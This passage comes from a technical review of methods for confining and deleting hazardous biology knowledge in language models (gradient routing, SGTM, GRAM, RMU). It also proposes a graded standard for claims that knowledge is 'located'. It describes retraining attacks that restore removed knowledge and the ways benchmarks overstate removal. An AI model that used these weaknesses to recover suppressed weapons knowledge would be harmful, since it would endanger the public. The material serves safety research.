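General damage might still explain the slow relearning, since SGTM needed about 6% more compute than ordinary training to reach the same performance on general subjects. Shilov and colleagues therefore repeated the test with filtered models whose training they had stopped early, so that all the models began with similar performance on general subjects. SGTM then took about as long to relearn biology as the mildly filtered model, which makes general damage an unlikely explanation. But SGTM's error on biology fell faster at first, and Shilov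 and colleagues suggest that some of the knowledge was removed only superficially and came back easily.

### Unlabelled text: absorption and leakage

A real training set will contain hazardous text that nobody has labelled. A filter lets this text through, and the model learns from it in the usual way. With gradient routing, much of what the model learns from unlabelled text can still end up in the reserved weights. Cloud and colleagues call this absorption and propose that it happens in three steps:

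1. Labelled text creates features in the reserved region that are useful for the whole subject.
2. These features also help predict unlabelled text on the subject, which lowers the error there.
3. With less error left to correct, the other weights have less reason to develop the same features.

One of their experiments shows that a narrow label can affect more than the token it covers. In a model with 303 million weights, they routed learning about the single token "California" through one number in the residual stream. After training, the tokens most closely associated with that number also included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", which they had not routed.

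Shilov and colleagues looked for absorption more directly in a model trained on the same children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the target. They switched the masks off and measured how strongly each text would change the weights. Spanish text would mainly have changed the reserved weights and English text the others, as expected if absorption occurs. But Spanish would have changed the unreserved weights almost as much as English would, so the size of the changes can't show that little Spanish entered those weights.

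To estimate how much did, they trained ordinary models on all the English stories and varying amounts of Spanish. They then found the amount that gave the same error on Spanish as the SGTM model after deletion:

$$\text{leakage} = \frac{\text{Spanish tokens an ordinary model needs for the same error}}{\text{unlabelled Spanish tokens in SGTM training}}.$$

In one run, SGTM training included 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens. After deletion, the model predicted Spanish as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens. Leakage is the ratio of the second number to the first, here about 0.007. A filtered model has a leakage of 1 by definition, since it learns normally from everything the filter misses. In the largest model, with 64 million weights, leakage stayed between 0.005 and 0.02 when up to 40% of the Spanish text was unlabelled. Leakage was higher in smaller models.

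These figures may understate how much Spanish remained. Deletion can make a model assign far too low a probability to Spanish words, which raises its error even if it still knows some Spanish. Shilov and colleagues corrected for this in their other tests but not in this one. Spanish is also easy to isolate because many of its tokens rarely occur in English, whereas dangerous biology shares most of its vocabulary with harmless biology.

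### GRAM and its removable modules

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended the idea to several subjects at once. Their method, gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), adds a small extra MLP to every block for each subject. In their main experiment, the subjects were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and code in Lisp, a programming language that stood in for specialized code. The output of a block's MLPs is

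$$h_{\text{out}} = \text{core}(h) + \sum_i m_i\,\text{module}_i(h),$$

where $m_i$ is 1 if module $i$ is on and 0 if it is off. With four modules, one trained model has 16 possible combinations. The models had 800 million weights in the shared part, and each module added 49 million. They trained on about 16 billion tokens of general text and 40 million for each of the four subjects.

The researchers scored each model by compute ratio, the fraction of an ordinary model's training needed to reach the same prediction error. A model that scores 0.5 predicts only as well as the ordinary model did halfway through training. GRAM's scores closely matched those of filtering, both on the subjects the models were meant to keep and on those they were meant to lose. Filtering needed five training runs to produce five versions of the model, whereas GRAM needed one.

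A smaller experiment with children's stories gives a more detailed comparison. It used models with 26 million weights, in which four of 48 story topics had their own modules. MaxEnt is an unlearning method that makes a trained model's predictions on the target text as uncertain as possible.

| Method | General stories | Topics kept | Topics removed | Removed topics after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
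| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

A score of 0.77 doesn't necessarily mean that knowledge of the removed topics survived. The filtered models were trained without any stories on those topics and still scored 0.78, because a model can learn most of what it needs to predict such stories from stories on other topics.

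Roland and colleagues also trained models of seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion weights. GRAM's results stayed close to those of filtering at every size, and larger models fell further behind an ordinary model of the same size on the removed subjects. But the two largest sizes had only one run each. At 5 billion weights, GRAM scored unusually high on the subject it kept, which the researchers attribute to a change in how they combined gradients.

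The compute ratio is also a relative measure. Roland and colleagues point out in a blog post that, in absolute terms, larger models are still better at the removed subjects. Someone worried about misuse would care more about the absolute level. Anthropic, which collaborated on the research, says it has not used GRAM in any production model and isn't sure it ever will.

### What GRAM leaves in the shared weights

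GRAM doesn't confine a subject to its module as strictly as SGTM does. Training on virology always updates the virology module, but it also updates the shared core with a set probability. This probability was 0.5 in the 800-million-weight models, so about half of the virology batches updated the core. Deleting the module therefore may not delete everything the model learned from those batches.

The researchers measured the effect of this probability on the children's stories:

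| Probability that target text updates the core | General stories | Topics kept | Topics removed | Removed topics after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| 1 | 0.97 | 1.04 | 0.89 | 0.97 |

Letting target text update the core improves the model at everything, including the topics it is supposed to lose. When every target batch updates the core, a short retraining restores the model's performance on those topics almost to normal.

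At a probability of 0, GRAM scores lower than the filtered models on removed topics (0.69 against 0.78), although neither core was trained on labelled target text. GRAM's core is also weaker on general stories, which probably explains part of the difference. So when GRAM matches filtering at a higher probability, a small amount of surviving knowledge may be offsetting slightly weaker general ability. Comparing GRAM with a filtered model of equal general ability, as Shilov and colleagues did, would help separate these effects.

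When labels are incomplete, filtering leaves more of the targeted knowledge in the shared weights than GRAM does. Roland and colleagues removed half of the labels at random and trained models with 400 million weights. GRAM let unlabelled text update the core and all four modules, while filtering treated it as general text. After deletion, GRAM scored 0.60 on the removed subjects and the filtered model scored 0.85. On general text, GRAM was only slightly worse (0.96 against 0.99). The researchers attribute the advantage to absorption but haven't tested that explanation directly. In practice, labelling errors are unlikely to be random. For example, a classifier might consistently miss hazardous material in forum posts, leaving the modules with few labelled examples of such posts.

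### How far the three systems meet the engram criteria

| Criterion | Gradient routing (virology) | SGTM (Wikipedia biology) | GRAM (800 million weights) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Necessity | Partly shown, after repair | Shown, but the model knew little biology before deletion | Shown |
| Sufficiency | Not tested | Weak | Good within the same model |
| Specificity | Poor before repair | Good on general subjects, moderate on related ones | Good between subjects, untested on close neighbours |
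| Completeness | Unclear without a filtered model | Close to filtering | Close to filtering, under a small attack |

Most tests of SGTM took place after deletion, so its weakness on sufficiency is easy to miss. Before its reserved weights were deleted, the Wikipedia model predicted biology only as well as an ordinary model trained with 85% less compute. After deletion, the figure was 99%. By this measure, the model had never learned most of the biology it lacked after deletion. Fully masked training evidently did not produce a compact store of what an ordinary model knows about biology.

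Shilov and colleagues also tried a looser version, with more reserved units and fewer masks. Its shortfall was 30% before deletion and 88% after. This is much better evidence that the reserved weights held the biology knowledge, because deleting them made a large difference to a model that knew the subject reasonably well. But deletion left more of that knowledge in the model than filtering did, which had a shortfall of about 95%. A developer who wants one model for vetted users and another for the public would have to accept some of this trade-off.

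GRAM provides stronger evidence of necessity and specificity. Whichever subject's module the researchers remove, the model gets worse at that subject and preserves the others. Ablation studies of ordinary language models rarely find this double dissociation. The researchers also turned single modules up gradually from 0 to 1. Turning up the virology module raised the virology score to about 0.98 without affecting performance on general text.

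This is good evidence that the module is sufficient, but only when combined with the core it trained with. Virology text also updated that core, so the module might work partly by using virology knowledge stored there. Copying the module into a model whose core had never trained on virology would test this.

Roland and colleagues ran a close equivalent with another method. They trained a core without the four subjects, froze it, and then trained a small add-on (a low-rank adapter, or LoRA) for each subject. With the virology add-on switched on, the model scored about 0.95 on virology. If the labels were right, whatever the model learned from the virology papers had to be in that add-on, because only the add-on could change. These add-ons are arguably a better design than GRAM for a developer who needs to prove completeness. But they worked less well when several were on at once, and they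 left as much knowledge in the core as filtering did when half of the labels were missing.

Specificity is harder to show for subjects closely related to the hazardous one. After deletion, SGTM performed as well on medicine, chemistry and the environment as an ordinary model trained with 38% less compute. The equivalent reduction in compute was 7% with the mild filter and 67% with the strict one. GRAM's tests compare virology with subjects as different as nuclear physics and Lisp, so a model could pass them even if deleting the virology module also removed harmless knowledge about vaccines.

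The GRAM attack used about half a million tokens per subject, with up to 200 passes over them, making it smaller than the one O'Brien and colleagues ran on their filtered models. The attack did not grow with the models and their training data, which may be one reason larger models resisted it better. The evidence for all three systems also relies on prediction error, which Shilov and colleagues caution may not reflect performance on real tasks. Their models were too small to give meaningful results on WMDP.

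### Why this says little about ordinary models

These experiments show that training can put much of a model's knowledge of a subject into weights that researchers choose in advance. The choice can be almost arbitrary. In the virology experiment, Cloud and colleagues used the first 80 neurons in each layer. But the masks kept the knowledge there, and ordinary training doesn't use masks.

GRAM provides a rough check of what happens when target text can change the shared core weights freely, as in ordinary training. The probability of updating the core was set to 1, but the model still had a separate module for each topic. Deleting the target topic's module left a score of 0.89, which rose to 0.97 after retraining. Much of the knowledge had therefore also ended up in the core, even though the topic's module was always available.

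Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, used SGTM to study entanglement, the degree to which target knowledge and other knowledge share structure in the network. They trained six models of the same design and size as the Wikipedia model, on the same data. One had ordinary training throughout, and the others used SGTM for the last 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of the training steps. Models with more SGTM training showed a greater difference between their final activations on biology articles and those on other articles.

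The researchers applied three unlearning methods to each model rather than deleting the reserved weights, and didn't specify which weights were reserved. They then compared the harm to other knowledge once the error on biology had risen by 0.4.

| Unlearning method | Reduction in harm to other knowledge in the most separated models, compared with the ordinary model |
|---|---|
| Weighted gradient ascent (raises the error on biology, especially where the model is confident) | About 4 times |
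| RMU | About 4 times |
| Weight divergence (rewards distance from the original weights) | About 1.3 times |

The weight divergence result is uncertain because the six models' error ranges overlap. With RMU, the harm was very small in every model, and the model with only 20% SGTM did about as well as the most separated ones. The clearest evidence comes from weighted gradient ascent, where the three models with the most SGTM did clearly better than the other three.

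Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that SGTM may have changed more than entanglement. The models probably also differed in how much biology they had learned. Shilov and colleagues found that a fully masked model of this design learns biology poorly, so its error on biology is high even before unlearning. Raising a high error by 0.4 undoes less learning than raising a low one by the same amount, which could make unlearning look less harmful in the most separated models. SGTM also changes where the model stores biology, so the experiment can't fully distinguish the effect of entanglement from that of location.

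If entanglement is even part of the explanation, the results suggest that ordinary training leaves biology more mixed with other knowledge than SGTM does. They may also help explain why Lee and colleagues gained nothing from knowing which weights held the information about their planted authors, because confining knowledge to known weights doesn't necessarily separate it from everything else the model uses.

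Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, encountered the same mixing when they tried to move hazardous knowledge within already trained models. They used mixture-of-experts models, whose selectable parts are small MLPs called experts, and copied the experts that were selected much more often for hazardous text than for general text. They then continued training, updating only the copies on hazardous text and only the originals on general text.

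Deleting the copied experts lowered accuracy on WMDP's biology questions by 48.4 percentage points in one model, while its MMLU score changed by less than 3. But some of the knowledge stayed in the original experts and in parts that this training never changed, such as the attention blocks, so the researchers finished with a light round of RMU. After 250 million tokens of ordinary fine-tuning, the cleaned model's biology score rose only from 32.4% to 42.8%, compared with a rise from 44.1% to 78.3% with the best competing method. However, the researchers reattached the copied experts for the fine-tuning and deleted them again afterwards. The result is useful to a developer who controls the whole process, but someone who retrained the released model wouldn't have those experts to absorb the hazardous knowledge.

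The researchers say they only weakened the original experts that the model used most for hazardous text, because setting those experts to zero would have severely damaged the model's general abilities.

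## A graded standard applied to a hazardous-knowledge claim

Researchers use "located" for results of very different strength, from a probe that can read an answer in a model's activations to a module whose deletion leaves the model with about as little hazardous knowledge as one trained on filtered data. The scale below sorts the tests into five levels and states the claim that each level supports. It combines the engram criteria with the controls from the experiments above, and no journal, developer or regulator has adopted it.

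| Level | What researchers do | What they may say if the part passes |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Readable | Train a probe on the part's activations, with control labels, and test it on new questions | An observer can read the answer from this part |
| 2. Selectively needed | Ablate the part, then test the target questions and closely related ones | Without this part, the model fails the target questions but not their neighbours |
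| 3. More so than random parts | Repeat the ablation on many random parts of the same size and type | This part matters more than comparable parts |
| 4. Sufficient when transferred | Copy the part's weights into a model that lacks the knowledge | This part supplies the knowledge |
| 5. Complete | Compare the ablated model with one that never learned the subject, before and after the same further training | Without this part, the model behaves like one that never learned the subject |

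A part can pass one level and fail a lower one, so researchers should report each level separately. Most of the component sets that Li and Subramani tested, for example, passed the random control at level 3 without being selective. Level 1 isn't a prerequisite for the others either, because a model may need a part even if no probe can read the answer from it.

Few published results reach the top of the scale. The virology add-on that Roland and colleagues trained on top of a frozen core comes closest to level 4, as the core had not been trained on virology. At level 5, Shilov and colleagues' Wikipedia model came close to its filtered counterparts, while RMU fell far short.

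### Other proposals for matching claims to evidence

In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) grade interpretability claims with a ladder that the computer scientist Judea Pearl devised for causal questions. Its three rungs are association, intervention and counterfactuals (what would have happened in one particular case). Evidence from one rung doesn't justify a claim on the next. In their example, if a probe predicts from one layer whether a model will refuse a request, researchers may say that refusal is decodable there, but not that the layer computes it. If changing the layer changes how often the model refuses, they may say that the layer affects refusal under the conditions they tested, but not that they have found the refusal mechanism.

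Level 1 of the standard falls on this ladder's association rung, and levels 2 to 5 all fall on its intervention rung. Dividing the intervention rung more finely is useful for hazardous knowledge because the most serious mistakes happen there, such as mistaking a component that passes information along for one that stores it, or suppressed knowledge for deleted knowledge.

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, a different paper with the same short title, propose that anyone who makes a causal claim about a model's internals should say that it is causal, name the strategy behind it and list its assumptions. They should also test at least one assumption and explain how the conclusion would change if it were false. Lin and Liu searched the main text of ten well-known papers and found no section devoted to such assumptions. They report the same for a larger set of 30, but this evidence is weaker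 because the two people who coded that set saw only titles, abstracts and publication details. Neither sample was random.

A reporting checklist would require researchers to state which knowledge they mean, which questions test it, whether they claim readout, causal effect or editability, which units they count, how large the part may be, and how they measured the result. These entries make a claim precise enough to test, but they don't rank the evidence, since a researcher could complete every line for a part that passes only level 1. The scale also depends on the checklist, because calling a part "needed" means little until someone has named the questions and the size of the part.

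### A claim about 1% of the weights

Suppose a developer says that 1% of a model's weights hold its knowledge of dangerous biology. The developer sets those weights to zero and tests the model on four-choice questions, after dropping the ones that other models can answer from the options alone, so that 25% is a fair estimate of chance. The share of knowledge lost is

$$\text{loss} = \frac{\text{accuracy before} - \text{accuracy after}}{\text{accuracy before} - 25\%}.$$

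| Questions and weights ablated | Before | After | Loss above chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard questions, claimed 1% | 65% | 30% | 87.5% |
| Neighbouring biology, claimed 1% | 70% | 52% | 40% |
| Hazard questions, average of 50 random regions | 65% | 63% | 5% |

When the developer then trains the ablated model on hazardous text, its accuracy on the hazard questions returns to 58%. A comparable model that learned from filtered data reaches only 35% after the same training.

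No one has trained a probe on this region, so level 1 is untested. At level 2, the region is clearly needed to answer the hazard questions, but it isn't selective, because ablating it also removes two fifths of the model's above-chance accuracy on harmless neighbouring questions. The developer should set a limit for this loss before the experiment, say 10%, because almost any result can look selective if the limit is chosen afterwards.

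### What fifty random regions can prove

The random regions support the claim at level 3, and the strength of that support can be calculated. Let $w$ be the number of random regions and $b$ the number of them that do at least as much damage as the claimed region. *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) gives the conditions under which the p-value is exactly

$$p = \frac{b+1}{w+1}.$$

The p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if the claimed region were no different from a random one. With 50 random regions, the smallest possible value is 1/51, or about 0.02. It can't be zero, because some region the developer never drew might do just as much damage. *Permutation p-values should never be zero* (2016) warns that much public software reports zero anyway. A reported zero is especially misleading when researchers correct for testing several candidates, because multiplying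 it by the number of candidates still gives zero.

To calculate $p$, the developer has to report how many of the 50 comparison regions lowered accuracy to 30% or below, not just the average of 63%. If none did, $p$ is 1/51. If two did, perhaps because they contained weights that the model needs for everything, $p$ is 3/51, or 0.059. A p-value of 0.001 requires at least 999 comparison regions. A developer who tests ten candidate regions and wants an overall error rate of 5% needs about 199 for each.

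The formula also assumes that, if the claimed region were nothing special, it would be no more likely than any other to rank first. Using the same questions to find the region and to test it breaks this assumption. Suppose all regions matter equally and differ only by luck on a particular set of questions. If a developer tries 1,000 regions and keeps the most damaging one, the probability that it will beat 50 fresh random regions on those questions is 1,000/1,050, or 95%. The developer must therefore fix the region, the replacement value and the set of neighbouring questions first, then test on held-out questions, where earlier luck gives no advantage.

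Even a very small p-value would show only that this region is unusual, which might be because it supports biology in general. To check, the developer could enlarge the random regions until they also lower accuracy on neighbouring biology to 52%. If they reduced accuracy on the hazard questions by the same proportion, it would fall to about 49%. The claimed region's 30% would then show that it affects hazardous material disproportionately, even though it isn't selective enough to pass level 2.

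### Transfer and completeness

Nobody has tested level 4 in this example. The obvious test, copying the 1% into the filtered model, could fail even if the claim were true, because two separately trained models may not use the same internal signals. A better design would start from one partly trained model, continue training one copy with the hazardous text and another without it, then move the region from the first copy to the second. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes an easier test of sufficiency, which copies the part's activation, rather than its weights, from a run on a prompt with the target information into a run without it. As with causal tracing, a part that only relays the information can also pass this test.

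The claim fails level 5. After further training, the ablated model scores 33 points above chance and the filtered model only 10. That 23-point difference is more than half of the original model's 40-point margin above chance. Zeroing the region erased its weights, so further training could not have recovered knowledge from there, and the advantage must come from the other 99% of the weights. Some of it may come from knowledge of related biology, which the developer could check with Deeb and Roger's split into independent facts.

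To be accurate, the developer would have to report that the model needs this 1% to answer these hazard questions in the usual way, and needs it much more than it needs a typical random 1%. The developer would also have to report that the region supports a good deal of harmless biology knowledge, and that much of what the model needs to recover the answers lies elsewhere. The developer could not claim that the region holds the model's knowledge of dangerous biology, or that deleting it removes that knowledge.

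### What the hazard questions measure

A claim about Australia's capital can be tested by asking for the capital, but WMDP, the most widely used hazard test, deliberately avoids asking for the most dangerous information. Li and colleagues instead wrote questions about its precursors, neighbours and components. For example, a cyberweapon needs a payload, a trigger and a way to spread, and a question may cover one of these without describing a working weapon. In their view, a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker, but one with a high score isn't necessarily dangerous, since it may be unable to combine the pieces in the right order. A low score is weaker evidence of missing knowledge if the model has been edited, because the edit may have only suppressed that knowledge.

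The WMDP Benchmark reports one direct check on its proxy, a private test using 122 biology questions that were removed during development as too sensitive to publish. Two models scored about the same on these questions as on the public ones, both before and after unlearning with CUT. This is useful evidence that the public questions track more sensitive knowledge, at least for that method. But both sets measure whether a model can pick the right option, not whether it can help someone finish a project.

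High scores on WMDP's biology questions are now common. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) lists four open models that score between 78.1% and 86.4%. In *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework*, Krishna, Memelli and colleagues (2026) show that such a score may be a poor measure of practical skill. Two of Amazon's models each scored about 82%. On questions that require finding a mistake in a laboratory procedure, the older model scored 34% and the newer one 49%. On a difficult test of virology troubleshooting, they scored 15% and 29%, respectively.

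Amazon also commissioned a study, with nearly 800 participants, of how much the newer model would help people plan attacks. The study found that the model was below Amazon's overall threshold for weapons risk, which is roughly the point at which a model lets a non-expert reliably build and use such a weapon. So a model can score 82% without crossing that threshold, although its safeguards may have contributed to the result. The study also found that the model gave meaningful help with radiological attacks, which WMDP doesn't cover.

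Newer tests come closer to laboratory work but still have limits. Reflection AI reports that its Beam model scored 52% on the text-only part of the same virology test, where experts scored 21.1%, but cautions that the test doesn't measure successful laboratory work or how much a model would improve a user's performance. A developer could also run such tests on the ablated model. If WMDP accuracy fell to 30% but troubleshooting hardly changed, the region would matter more for exam questions than for troubleshooting, the skill that worries people. The claim should therefore name the test and say the region is "needed for WMDP biology questions" rather than "needed for making biological weapons".

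### Shared knowledge, hidden copies and secret questions

Hazardous biology overlaps with useful biology. Roland and colleagues give the example of vaccine manufacture, which draws on some of the same knowledge as weapons development. The overlap also makes documents hard to label. Shilov and colleagues note that one classifier for hazardous biology caught 98% of the relevant documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were relevant. Li and colleagues were unsure whether the benefits of unlearning their chemistry questions would outweigh the damage, and didn't attempt it.

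Perfect selectivity may therefore be impossible, so the filtered model is again a fairer standard. If the filtered model scores 66% on neighbouring biology, then 4 of the 18 points lost in the invented example result from not knowing the hazardous material, and the other 14 are avoidable damage. If it scores 52%, the region is no less selective than filtering.

A broad exam can hide damage to knowledge close to the unlearned material, so questions about that knowledge need a separate score. *Forget What Matters, Keep the Rest* (2026) unlearns WMDP's biology and cybersecurity material and measures what the model retains by its accuracy on MMLU, which has 57 subjects. If each subject counted equally, the 29.5-point fall in virology that CUT caused would lower the MMLU average by only about half a point.

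Errors also do more harm here than they do with trivia. If an edit fails to remove the fact that Canberra is Australia's capital, someone can repeat the edit. If dangerous knowledge survives in a model with public weights, nobody can recall the copies already downloaded. Even if 30 randomly chosen ways of questioning the ablated model all fail to recover the knowledge, the 95% upper confidence bound on the success rate of such methods is about 9.5%, since $0.905^{30}$ is about 0.05. That may be acceptable for trivia, but an attacker doesn't choose methods at random and needs only one that works.

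Finally, outsiders can't repeat the most relevant tests, because publishing the questions would spread hazardous information. A trusted third party could hold the questions and report only the scores. Before the test, the developer could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the list of weights, which would later prove that the region hadn't changed without revealing which weights it contained. Together, these steps would meet the requirements for held-out questions and a fixed region, though readers would still have to trust the third party's judgement about which questions represent real danger.

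### How much evidence each use needs

Few developers need all five levels. A developer who wants an alarm for conversations about nerve agents needs level 1 and the rate of false alarms on harmless chemistry. The alarm can work even if the model never uses the signal that the alarm detects.

A developer who runs a model on its own servers may want to switch off part of it for the public. That requires level 2, with tests that include the prompts and any fine-tuning available to users. Level 3 is unnecessary here, because the switch would still work even if switching off a random 1% worked equally well. Switching off the invented region might be tolerable in a general chatbot but a poor choice in a product for biologists.

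Serving vetted users requires more, since the knowledge has to work when the module containing it is on. A removable module is one solution, but O'Brien and colleagues suggest another that doesn't require locating the knowledge. A company could serve everyone the same filtered model and let only trusted users connect it to a database of sensitive papers, because filtered models can still use information in the prompt. For the same reason, even complete removal doesn't make a model safe if an attacker can supply the missing text.

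Showing where a model stores something requires evidence at levels 2 to 4. Level 5 isn't required, because a part can store knowledge even if another copy exists. Engram researchers similarly expect a memory to have several components.

For releasing weights publicly, the requirement is almost the reverse, with level 5 essential and the others optional. If a model withstands every attack as well as one that never learned the subject, it doesn't matter which weights the developer changed or whether anyone can identify where the knowledge was. Neither data filtering nor the random noise that Siddiqui and colleagues used depends on a claim about location. A developer who claims that deleting a particular part made the model safe also needs levels 2 and 3 to support that claim.

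Level 5 requires a comparable model trained on filtered data, but a developer who had one could release it instead of the edited model. At the size of the largest models, nobody is likely to pay for a second training run just to check an edit. The developer could compare edited and filtered versions of smaller models of the same design, as Roland and colleagues did for models of up to 5 billion weights, and see whether the gap between them grows or shrinks with size. The developer could also teach the full-size model an invented subject, remove it with the same method, and compare the result with a copy saved before that training. Both tests are indirect. Results may change beyond the sizes tested, and knowledge that a model acquires late is often easier to remove than what it learned in general training. A developer who relies on either test should say that the full-size model has not itself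 passed level 5.
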